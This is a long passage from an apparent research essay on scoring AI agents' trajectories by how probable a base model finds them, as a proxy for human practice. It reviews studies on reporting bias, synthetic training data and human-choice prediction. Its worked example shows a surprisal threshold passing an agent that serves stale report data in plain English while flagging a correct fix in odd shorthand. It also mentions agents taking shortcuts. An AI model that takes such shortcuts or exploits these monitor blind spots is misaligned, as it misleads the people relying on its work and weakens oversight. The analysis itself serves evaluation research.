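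News and fiction overrepresent remarkable events. When Shwartz and Choi gave GPT-2 XL the sentence "The man turned on the faucet" and asked for the result, one continuation had water flowing into a bathtub and another had the man's blood spraying everywhere. They suggest that BERT overestimated how often people die because it was trained partly on Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead historical figures, while RoBERTa was trained on web text and overestimated murders and arrests.

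Code histories, bug-tracker tickets and forum threads come closest to a record of work. A code history shows which changes engineers made and in what order, often with a reason, but it omits any fixes they tried and deleted before saving. Forum threads contain more of the failed attempts, but people usually start a thread when they are stuck, so easy jobs rarely appear.

Finished products omit most of the process that produced them. The final version of the report's code shows that someone added an index, but not that they first spent an hour looking in the wrong place. Research papers also leave out most of the process, and the training data contains many of them. The OLMo 2 developers drew their final-stage data from a collection with 58.6 billion tokens of academic papers, compared with 1.26 billion from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

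Still, pretraining text contains a great deal of procedural detail, and a researcher can use the prompt to select the relevant kind. If $k$ stands for a kind of document, the probability that the model gives an action after prompt $x$ is

$$q(a \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, q(a \mid x, k).$$

A prompt that looks like a bug-tracker ticket moves most of the weight $P(k \mid x)$ to tickets. If engineers write ten times as much about each instance of B as about each instance of A in blog posts, but only twice as much in tickets, then B's share falls from 53% in blog posts to 18% in tickets, much closer to the true 10%.

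But the prompt can only shift weight among documents that exist. If every kind of document leaves out the check on the test copy, no prompt will make the model's probabilities reflect how often engineers do it. We also usually don't know $w$ for any kind of document, so we can't calculate how much bias remains. To find out, we have to compare the model's probabilities with the choices of real people.

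### What models learn about plausible events

Researchers have studied what base models learn from this text by comparing the probabilities they assign to short sentences. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom. In some pairs, one event was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, one event was only unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

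The models favored the plausible sentence in 93 to 98% of the pairs where the other sentence described an impossible event, but in only 74 to 84% of those where it described an unlikely one. Average human ratings favored the plausible sentence in 100% of the impossible pairs and 95% of the unlikely ones. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, since people rarely write about impossible events but often write about unlikely ones. The models' weaker performance on unlikely events is a problem for judging agents, because most strange actions by an agent are possible but unlike what people do.

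Comparing paired sentences is also easier than scoring an agent, because both sentences contain the same words. Across all the sentences, the scores for plausible and implausible events overlapped heavily, and word frequency and sentence length affected the scores. Kauf and colleagues concluded that the raw probability of a description can't directly measure plausibility.

Even the models' success at ranking possible events above impossible ones depends on which sentences researchers compare. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the doctor" and on versions with a different last word. "Guest" is off-topic but makes the event unusual rather than impossible, while "medication" fits the topic but makes the event impossible. Llama 3 8B gave sentences like the "doctor" one a higher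 probability than those like the "medication" one in 98% of pairs, but it ranked sentences like the "guest" one above the "medication" kind in only 31%.

Every model performed at or below chance on that last comparison. Larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, a model with 14 million parameters scored 30% at the end of training, and one with 6.9 billion scored 28%. The English test had only 154 pairs, and all its impossible events had an inanimate object doing something that only a living being can do. But a smaller test in Mandarin gave similar results.

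For the nightly report, this suggests that a base model could overrate C, serving yesterday's file again. Words like "report", "yesterday" and "copy" fit the topic, which may raise C's probability even though hardly any engineer would choose it. A sensible fix borrowed from an unrelated field could get a lower probability because its vocabulary is unexpected.

The models may nevertheless encode more information than their output probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. They took pairs of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice and one about chilling it with fire, subtracted the numbers for one from those for the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs. This average is a direction inside the model that separates, for example, probable events from impossible ones.

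In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. They also did better on pairs with misleadingly related words. So some of the errors come from using probability as the score, and the model may have learned the distinction. However, the method needs labelled example pairs. Experts can label fire as an impossible way to chill a drink, but labelling an agent's fixes as typical or atypical requires the knowledge of human practice that we hoped to get from the model.

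Even a perfect record of how often people take each action would not distinguish a fix that every engineer has rejected from one that no engineer has thought of, because both have a frequency of zero. Similarly, in *Shades of Zero* (2025), people gave almost the same near-zero likelihood to impossible events and to inconceivable ones, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, although they could easily tell the two apart.

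### How much of the text did people write?

So far we have assumed that people wrote the training data. That was roughly true for the models of 2020, but developers now deliberately add text written by other language models. They add much of it in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

Much of OLMo 2's specialised mid-training data is synthetic, according to its developers. The largest synthetic source, a set of mathematics texts called TinyGSM-MIND, contained 6.48 billion tokens, about five times as many as Stack Exchange. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) identifies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, as the writer of these texts. GPT-4o wrote another 230 million tokens. The same collection held 17 billion tokens of instruction data, which consists of requests followed by suitable answers. The resulting "base" model has therefore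 already learned from an assistant's writing and seen many examples of the request-and-answer format.

The successor's mid-training set of 100 billion tokens also includes synthetic "thinking" text, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). One source of this text, the General Reasoning Mix, supplies 1.87% of the set.

Even a small share of synthetic text in the pretraining data can have a large effect on an agent's score, because a base model predicts the kind of document that its prompt resembles. An agent's trajectory contains long stretches of explicit reasoning, so it looks more like synthetic thinking text than like anything an engineer would post. When a base model scores that trajectory, it may rely mostly on what it learned from synthetic text that other language models wrote. A low surprisal would then show that the agent reasons like those models.

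Text from AI systems also gets into the data by accident. Web crawls since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 include pages that chatbots wrote, usually without a label, and agents now contribute code to public repositories. Suppose agents wrote 5% of the documents about jobs like the nightly report and chose C in 40% of them. Even if no person chose C, it would appear in 2% of these documents and have a surprisal of only 3.9 nats. As agents take a shortcut more often in public, the next base model assigns it a higher probability.

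A researcher can partly check for this with an open model. Lepori and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 2 released regular checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. A researcher could score the same trajectory with checkpoints from before and after mid-training to see how much that stage changed the result, although the earlier checkpoint would still have learned from any AI-written pages in the web crawl. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude because the companies don't disclose exactly what the training data contains.

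## How well do base models predict what people do?

Psychologists and economists have recorded millions of choices that people made in experiments, so researchers can compare a base model's probabilities with what people did. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection so far, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on memory, gambling, moral dilemmas, economic games, language and more. Each transcript gives the instructions, what the participant saw and what they answered, in order.

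In one experiment, participants pressed E if a compound word existed and R if it didn't. One participant correctly pressed R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed", but wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A model that always gives the right answer would fail to predict the response to "seaplane". A good model of people has to give mistakes a probability close to the rate at which people make them.

For each response, the model receives the transcript up to that point, including the same participant's earlier answers. Its score is the average surprisal of the actual responses, so a lower score is better. This reverses the procedure for judging an agent, because the researchers are using people's behaviour to test the model.

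### Base models against assistants

Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with post-trained versions of the same models. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training to process images.

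These effects are consistent but small. With a d of 0.14, if the surprisals were normally distributed, a random one from the base model would be lower than a random one from its reasoning version only about 54% of the time.

However, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models is growing. Across generations of Qwen models, base models became better at predicting people, while the average d for instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Many RL papers use an instruction-tuned model as the reference policy. With recent models, this choice therefore loses more accuracy in predicting people than it did with older ones.

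Earlier work had found the same pattern for text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 and OLMo models on nine collections of documents. The versions trained on human preferences predicted the documents worse than their base models did, even when these were conversations with assistants. The gap remained after the researchers trained both versions further on the kind of text being tested, so a change of format alone is unlikely to explain it.

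Describing a person may do little to improve a base model's predictions of what that person will do. Binz and colleagues put an interview before each transcript that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details where they had them. The interviews had almost no effect on predictions of that individual's responses, with d ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. Such descriptions may still help to predict groups, and the test didn't cover professional expertise, such as a database engineer's ten years of experience.

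### Why post-training makes the predictions worse

One possible explanation is that post-training only makes a model more confident. Suppose people accept a certain offer 70% of the time. A model that gives "accept" a probability of 70% has an average surprisal of 0.61 nats on their choices. A model that gives it 95% has an average surprisal of 0.93 nats, because it gives only 5% to refusal, which 30% of people choose. Yet "accept" is the most probable answer for both models, so both are right 70% of the time.

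Overconfidence can't be the only reason post-trained models predict people's choices less well than base models do. Binz and colleagues compared the models' top answers, which overconfidence alone wouldn't change, in experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models still matched people's choices less often, because post-training had changed which answer they ranked first.

Some of the extra confidence may come from the people who rate answers during preference training. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that raters tend to favour answers with a higher probability under a base model, even among equally correct ones. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes this preference for familiar text, called typicality bias, as one reason post-trained models write less varied text than base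 models.

A short calculation shows how the bias sharpens a model. As Shapira and colleagues note, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that the reference is a base model and that the reward is $r(y) = s(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, where $s$ is what raters think of the answer itself and $\alpha$ is the strength of their taste for probable text. Then

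$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives a 90% probability to adding an index (A) and 10% to recomputing only what has changed (B). If raters like both equally and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the bias raises the probability of A to 98.8% in the trained model.

Typicality bias alone would leave A in first place, so it can't explain the loss of accuracy that Binz and colleagues found. The other term, $s(y)$, can change the order, because raters may prefer an answer that people seldom choose. Training on examples doesn't always narrow a model. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the outputs of models fine-tuned on example texts were sometimes less varied than those texts and sometimes more, depending on the model and the dataset.

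The bias also makes it harder to validate base-model scores by asking people which of two trajectories looks more human. If people favour familiar text, they may agree with the base model simply because both respond to wording. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of what engineers do with a slow report.

### Where post-trained models predict people better

Shapira and colleagues found several limits to the base model's lead. They compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in games of several rounds. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In persuasion, a seller describes products to a buyer over 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The other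 decisions came from ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes.

Each comparison paired a base model with a post-trained model on one type of game, and the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions won. Base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22. They still won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text, and also when both received the post-trained model's chat format, so the prompt format didn't explain the result.

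The 235 comparisons leave out about half of the possible 480. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model gave the permitted answers too little probability, or in which neither model's correlation with people reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models still won clearly, by 380 to 100, but they won a smaller share of the comparisons.

The result reversed when there was no history between the players:

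| Decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

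The games played only once came from a set of 2,416 games, with about 93,000 human decisions. Post-trained models predicted these decisions better than base models did on all 12 types of game in the set.

Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people should do. For the one-shot games, they calculated the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Human choices correlated with it at 0.62, so theory described people fairly well. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. In repeated games, people bluff, retaliate and return favours, so they depart from the textbook answer and base models predict them better.

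This pattern also counts against the idea that post-training simply erases knowledge about people, since a model that had lost this knowledge should do worse everywhere. But the one-shot games, unlike the repeated ones, are also standard textbook examples, so post-trained models may do well on them partly because the training data discusses them so often.

The lottery result appears to conflict with Psych-201, where Binz and colleagues found that post-training hurt predictions in every domain, including risky choices. One likely reason is that the Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's earlier choices, so most responses resemble the later rounds of a game, while each lottery question stood alone. The results also rely on different measures, surprisal and correlation. Overconfidence raises a model's surprisal but can leave the correlation almost unchanged.

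An agent's first decision about the nightly report looks more like a first round, because there is no history yet and adding an index is the textbook answer. On this evidence, a post-trained model could predict an engineer's first move better than a base model does. The base model may be the better guide at later steps, which have a history, such as a failed fix or a colleague's objection. So we can't assume that the base model is the better reference at every step of a task.

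An assistant can also mislead as a reference, because it has been through post-training similar to the agent's and the two may depart from human practice in the same ways.

### Scoring agents with a model of people

A model that predicts people well doesn't necessarily judge agents well. Cao and colleagues provide the closest test of using a model to judge agents. For each of the 25 tasks in a set called MindGym, they used a network trained on human play as the human standard. These networks predicted people well, beating random guessing by an average of 38 percentage points on participants they hadn't seen in training.

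Cao and colleagues used the networks to score agents, people and very simple policies. The table gives averages, in nats per decision, over the 20 tasks for which they could estimate both measures. A log-probability closer to zero means more probable behaviour.

| Who is choosing | Average log-probability | KL divergence from the network |
|---|---|---|
| People not used in training | −0.438 | about 0 |
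| Policy that always takes the network's most probable action | −0.130 | 0.130 |
| Policy that repeats the best single action | −0.297 | 0.297 |
| Policy that chooses at random | −1.151 | 0.302 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without memory | −0.637 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with full memory | −0.409 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash without memory | −0.713 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash with full memory | −0.555 | 0.136 |

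Repeating one action scored at least as well as people did in 17 of the 20 tasks, and always taking the most probable action did so in all 20. The typical-set problem therefore also appears in data from real people.

The KL divergence corrects part of this. The policy that repeats one action has about the same divergence from people as the policy that chooses at random. But the policy that always takes the most probable action has a divergence of 0.130, lower than any agent in the study. Its divergence is low because the measure averages over the policy's own actions, and this policy only takes actions that people often take. Averaging over people's actions instead would make the divergence infinite, because people sometimes choose actions that the policy never takes.

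On N-back, the likelihood score can penalise an agent for playing properly. As described earlier, a policy that always answers "non-match" scored −0.249, while people scored −0.458. GPT-5.6 Luna without memory came close to that policy, answering "non-match" 96.3% of the time. Its accuracy, weighted equally between matches and non-matches, was at chance, but it scored −0.365. With a full record of the earlier items, its accuracy rose to 77.5% and its score fell to −0.472. Memory therefore made the agent less human-like if a higher score means more human, but it brought the score closer to the human average, from 0.093 nats away to 0.014.

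Across 23 tasks, giving agents memory raised their scores by an average of 0.168 nats per decision. Cao and colleagues could split this gain into two parts for DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models whose action probabilities they could recover. For three of the four memory designs, 76 to 95% of the gain came from more predictable choices, and the rest from a smaller divergence from people. For the fourth, which retrieved past events similar to the current one, the divergence went up. None of the changes in divergence was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

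Memory raised the agents' likelihood scores, but it also moved more of their habits over whole sessions outside the human range. Cao and colleagues chose 44 features, such as how often a player switches between options, and checked whether each agent fell within the range that the human-trained network produced when it played by itself. Agents without memory fell within the range for 53% of the features, and agents with memory for 34 to 47%, depending on the design.

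The clearest case is Castle two-step, a task in which players pass through two sets of three doors each round and learn which doors lead to valuable resources. GPT-5.6 Luna with full memory scored well above the human average, but it chose the same first door as in the previous round 95.8% of the time. The human-trained network did so 49.5% of the time on average, with a 95% range of 39.0 to 62.6%. Even when the goal had been reversed, several agents with memory repeated their first door 81 to 99% of the time after a successful round, compared with 25% for human participants.

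The score can miss this because the network predicts each choice from the agent's own history. Once a player has taken the left door 20 times in a row, they will probably take it again, so each further repetition has a high probability even though hardly anyone would have produced the whole sequence. A base model also conditions on everything the agent has written so far, so an agent's persistent habit can start to look normal in the same way.

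### States that people never reach

Agents also encounter situations that participants never did, and training and testing a model on human data provides little information about its probabilities there. Suppose people reach a certain state in one decision out of 10,000 and always take the same action in it. One model gives that action a probability of 10%, and another gives it 90%. Their surprisal differs by 2.2 nats in that state, but by only 0.0002 nats on average over all human decisions. No ordinary test would distinguish the two models, yet they would give very different scores to an agent that spends half its time in that state.

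If people never reach a state, human data doesn't constrain the model's probabilities there. The model still produces them, but it extrapolates from other situations, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge about their own networks.

Their experiments show that an agent can quickly leave the human path. They first kept agents on a fixed path generated by the human-trained network. At each step, they asked the agent what it would do, then carried out the path's next action instead. The agents' proposals differed from the path's actions 43 to 53% of the time. When agents could follow their own choices in Castle two-step, they faced different second doors from those on the path in two thirds of the rounds. Choosing between these two methods also changed which memory design came out best in four of eight comparisons.

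Psych-201 and the games study both use recorded human histories, so the models never have to continue from their own unusual decisions. A base model could do well in both and still give unreliable probabilities after an agent has taken many unusual steps. To test this, researchers would have to put people into the situations that agents create. For the nightly report, they could give an engineer the database as the agent had left it halfway through the task and record what she did next.

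### Better than an assistant, but is it calibrated?

We can read a low probability as "people rarely do this" only if the model is calibrated, meaning that people take about 10% of the actions to which it gives a probability of 10%. Showing that a model predicts people better than another model does is not enough to show that it is calibrated.

Suppose engineers choose A 90% of the time and B 10%. A base model assigns these choices probabilities of 60% and 40%, and an assistant assigns them 99.9% and 0.1%. The base model predicts the engineers' choices better, with an average surprisal of 0.55 nats against the assistant's 0.69, but it overestimates B's frequency fourfold. A model that assigned the true 90% and 10% would have an average surprisal of 0.33 nats.

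Correlation is an even weaker test of calibration. Suppose people accept a set of offers between 20% and 80% of the time, and a model always predicts a tenth of the true probability. Its probabilities correlate perfectly with the true rates, but they overstate the surprisal of every acceptance by 2.3 nats.

The correlations in the games study were also modest. At least one model reached 0.5 in only 4 of the 480 possible comparisons. Even a good model could have correlations this low, because individual choices are partly unpredictable. If people accept half of all offers 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, a model that knows these rates exactly has a correlation of only 0.4 with the individual decisions. Without an estimate of the highest achievable correlation, we can't say how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

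In Psych-201, the base model Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest average surprisal, 1.557 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for what the participant did. This figure is hard to interpret alone because some experiments offer two options and others ask for any word that comes to mind.

Centaur provides better evidence that base models have room to improve. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that weren't in its training data, and it predicted people better than Llama 3.1 70B did, with an average d of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. The starting model had therefore missed regularities in human behaviour that a model can learn from other experiments, and the gain from learning them is about twice the loss from reasoning training.

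The result shows that later training doesn't have to make models worse at predicting people. The effect depends on what the training rewards. However, *Centaur may have learned a shortcut that explains away psychological tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) questions what the model learned.

Cao and colleagues' networks passed a check of calibration. If a model is calibrated, its average surprisal on people's choices equals the entropy of its predictions, which is the average surprisal it would have if people chose with the probabilities it predicts. Over 20 tasks, the two differed by 0.002 nats. Errors in opposite directions could cancel in this average, but the networks also reproduced more specific patterns. In 14 of 16 tasks, such as one where players must notice that the better option has changed, the networks' predicted rates were within 6 percentage points of the human rates.

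These networks had records from hundreds or thousands of people doing the same task. The comparisons of base models with assistants don't include an equivalent check, and a base model would need to pass one for each kind of task we want to use it for. The check would require human data from that task, but researchers turned to base models because such data was scarce.

### From listed options to open-ended work

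Most of this evidence comes from tasks with a fixed set of options. A participant accepts or rejects, presses E or R, or picks one of four decks of cards. These tasks test whether a model can divide probability among known options, but not whether it would generate the options that people think of, which is most of the difficulty with the nightly report.

Listing the options also removes most of the variation in wording. Even if a base model predicted accept-or-reject decisions perfectly, we wouldn't know how well its probabilities for long trajectories reflect the choice between A and B.

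Participants in laboratory studies also differ from engineers at work. Many of the tasks are new to them, and most take less than an hour. An engineer has years of experience, knows who will read the report, and can ask a colleague or return to the work the next day. Binz and colleagues found that the gap between base and post-trained models varied across domains even within psychology, so we should be careful about assuming any particular figure for software work.

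A direct test would give the same slow report to many engineers, record which strategy each chose, and compare the frequencies with those in a base model's attempts. A hundred engineers would be enough to show whether the model gets the common strategies roughly right, but would show much less about the rare ones. If none of the hundred served yesterday's report again (C), the true share could still be as high as 3%.

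## Does low probability reflect the strategy or the wording?

Unusual wording can make an ordinary fix for the nightly report improbable, even under a base model that knows exactly how often engineers choose each fix. We can separate the influence of the strategy from that of the wording by summing over strategies, with $z$ standing for a strategy:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{task}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{task})\, P(\text{text} \mid z, \text{task}).$$

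Here $P(z \mid \text{task})$ is the probability of choosing the strategy, and $P(\text{text} \mid z, \text{task})$ is the probability of this exact wording from someone who has chosen it. A finished trajectory normally carries out a single strategy, so only one term of the sum matters and the surprisals add up:

$$-\ln P(\text{text} \mid \text{task}) = -\ln P(z \mid \text{task}) - \ln P(\text{text} \mid z, \text{task}).$$

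The base model supplies only the total on the left. The split adapts an equation from *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), a linguistics paper that divides a sentence's probability between its message and its grammar.

### The nightly report in plain and odd wording

Suppose the base model assigns 60% probability to adding an index (A), 0.1% to serving yesterday's report again (C), and the rest to other fixes. Suppose also that, for either strategy, plain wording adds 40 nats of surprisal and an odd private shorthand adds 70.

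| Trajectory | Strategy | Wording | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in plain wording | 0.5 nats | 40 nats | 40.5 nats |
| C in plain wording | 6.9 nats | 40 nats | 46.9 nats |
| A in odd wording | 0.5 nats | 70 nats | 70.5 nats |
| C in odd wording | 6.9 nats | 70 nats | 76.9 nats |

The base model assigns a much lower probability to the ordinary fix in odd wording than to the bad fix in plain wording. An evaluator who flagged every trajectory with a surprisal above 60 nats would stop an agent that added an index and described it in shorthand, but would pass one that served old figures and described that in clear English.

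The order of those two trajectories would reverse if the log-probability of the odd wording were less than ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.4 nats, below that of the plain wording. In the example, it is 30 nats below. If the wording probabilities stayed the same, the base model would have to give C a probability below about 1 in 18 trillion to reverse the order.

A 30-nat drop in log probability from wording is not extreme, since it is only 0.3 nats per token over a 100-token note. Even one arbitrary choice, such as picking one of 1,000 equally common index names, lowers the log probability as much as choosing a strategy with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

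### Matched and unmatched comparisons

In Hu and colleagues' analysis, the message corresponds to strategy and grammar corresponds to wording. They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical sentence, but a strategy has an enormous number of acceptable wordings, so wording should affect an agent's score more than grammar affects a sentence's score.

Their simplest example has eight short sentences, made by combining "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People rarely write about several moons, so the unlikely message lowered the sentence's probability more than the correct grammar raised it. In the report example, the wording likewise affects the probability more than the strategy does.

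Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. If two sentences convey the same message but only one is grammatical, the shared message should make their log-probabilities rise and fall together from pair to pair. The difference between their log-probabilities should also track the difference in how acceptable people find them. But when all the sentences are pooled, probability should separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones poorly.

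The results mostly fit the analysis. Log-probabilities within pairs were strongly correlated in both English and Chinese, and the gaps between them correlated with human ratings. In English, that second correlation weakened when the two sentences differed more in meaning, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear weakening.

In matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Hu and colleagues also calculated the chance that a random grammatical sentence from the pooled English data scores above a random ungrammatical one. That chance never exceeded 75%, even with corrections for length and word frequency, and raw probability did worse than the best corrected scores. The drop from 80% to 75% is modest, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the pooled test included some additional datasets.

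The loss is likely to be larger for agents, since long trajectories vary more in wording than short sentences do. In the report example, suppose the surprisal due to wording is normally distributed with the same average for both strategies. If its standard deviation is 3 nats, a random C trajectory has a higher surprisal than a random A trajectory 93% of the time. This falls to 67% with a standard deviation of 10 nats, and to 56%, close to chance, with 30 nats.

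To isolate the effect of strategy, we would need pairs of trajectories with the same wording but different plans. Agents don't produce such pairs on their own, so a researcher would have to construct them. The sentences about the nanny and the boy come close, since both versions use the same words for different events. Kauf and colleagues found that models' scores for such events stayed consistent between active and passive sentences, but less so between sentences with nearly the same meaning, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer".

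*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares language-model probability with methods based on a classifier's confidence for detecting unfamiliar text, using 14 pairs of English datasets. Probability was consistently better at detecting a change of background, such as a different genre, but worse at detecting a change of meaning. A new strategy expressed in familiar prose is closer to a change of meaning, so probability may be less suited to detecting it.

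### Different wordings compete for probability

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so every alternative wording of an answer takes some probability away from the others. Holtzman, West and colleagues showed in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) how this can make a model choose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question.

One multiple-choice question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is also right but isn't on the list, and this leaves less for "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing.

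A small change of detail can make an answer much less probable. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 as the reason a bar closed, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second roughly 55 times less likely. When Holtzman and colleagues put the reason first and measured the log-probability of the statement that the bar closed, both reasons gave about −12, because the model was scoring the same words each time.

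They made the same reversal for a whole set of questions about causes and effects, and argue that removing the competition accounts for the better results. The accuracy figures support this less clearly than the bar example does. Raw probability was more accurate on the reversed questions for four of the eight model sizes, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversal also changes the question slightly, since "so" and "because" aren't exact opposites, so this test can't precisely measure how much harm the competition does.

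Holtzman and colleagues also proposed a correction that divides an answer's probability by its probability after a generic phrase such as "because". An answer then scores well if the question makes it more likely than usual. With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where models choose how a passage continues.

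We can sometimes rule out that competition between wordings changed the model's choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the amount of competition as the probability of all wordings of the listed answers, minus the probability of the wordings on the list. Competition can't change the choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two most probable listed answers. For instance, if a model gives one listed answer 60%, another 20% and everything else 20%, the first is still the most probable even if all the remaining probability belongs to the second.

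This condition can hold in the bargaining games that Shapira and colleagues used, where the permitted decisions together received about 90% of the probability. It can't hold for exact trajectories, because a text with a surprisal of 40 nats has a probability of about 1 in 200 quadrillion, so any list of texts a researcher could write would cover almost none of the probability.

### Which tokens does post-training change?

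Post-training may mainly change an agent's style, in which case most of its extra surprisal would come from wording. Early evidence on chat assistants supported this. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how highly the base model ranked each token.

The base model also ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were greetings, connecting words or parts of safety warnings, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Words carrying factual content mostly stayed the same.

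The differences also shrank as a response went on. Once the text reads like an assistant's answer, the base model predicts more text in that style. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training had mostly taught the models an assistant's style. In support, they showed that strong base models given instructions and three example answers could match or beat some of their post-trained counterparts.

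But some of the tokens counted as stylistic also change what the model does. "Sorry" and "cannot" often begin a refusal, which is a different action from carrying out the request. The models also date from 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning heavily on reasoning tasks.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied that newer kind of training by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on the RL models' own responses to AIME problems. At each position, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Qwen2.5-32B's next-token distribution and the RL model's. This measure averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint, so it is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2.

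The divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions for a version trained with DAPO, and at over 98% for one trained with a more restrictive method, SimpleRL. For DAPO, the positions with large differences often held common function words, words used in reasoning and pieces of equations. Those with small differences held mostly numerals and operators. However, the same word could fall in either group. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large differences, but the models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

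Meng and colleagues then tested how much the differences matter. They generated text with one model and, where the two models diverged most, replaced its token with one sampled from the other. The table gives their results for the 2024 problems.

| Model writing most of the response | Source of the substituted tokens | Tokens actually changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
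| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The substituted base-model tokens were mostly sensible, and a human reader would often consider them interchangeable with the originals, but they still changed the probabilities of everything that followed. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' smaller substitution experiment, which recovered most of the gain from RL by changing about 4% of tokens.

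The 2023 and 2026 studies both found that post-training changes the model's choice of token at a small share of positions, and that the base model usually had the new choice among its leading candidates. They reached different conclusions about whether those changes are superficial, partly because they examined different kinds of training. Learning to sound like an assistant may need only changes of style, while solving competition problems needs better reasoning. The newer results also show that we can't classify a token as wording just because it looks minor, since an ordinary connecting word may lead the model to check its work or try another method.

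The accuracy figures don't show how often this happened, because Meng and colleagues didn't classify the solution methods. Some substitutions may have changed the method, and others may have caused mistakes within the same method.

The tokens that matter also need not have high surprisal. At the positions where DAPO had changed the distribution most, only about 5% of the RL model's top choices had a probability below 1% under the base model. The other 95% each had a surprisal of at most 4.6 nats. Searching a trajectory for its most surprising token could therefore easily miss the place where the agent changed its plan.

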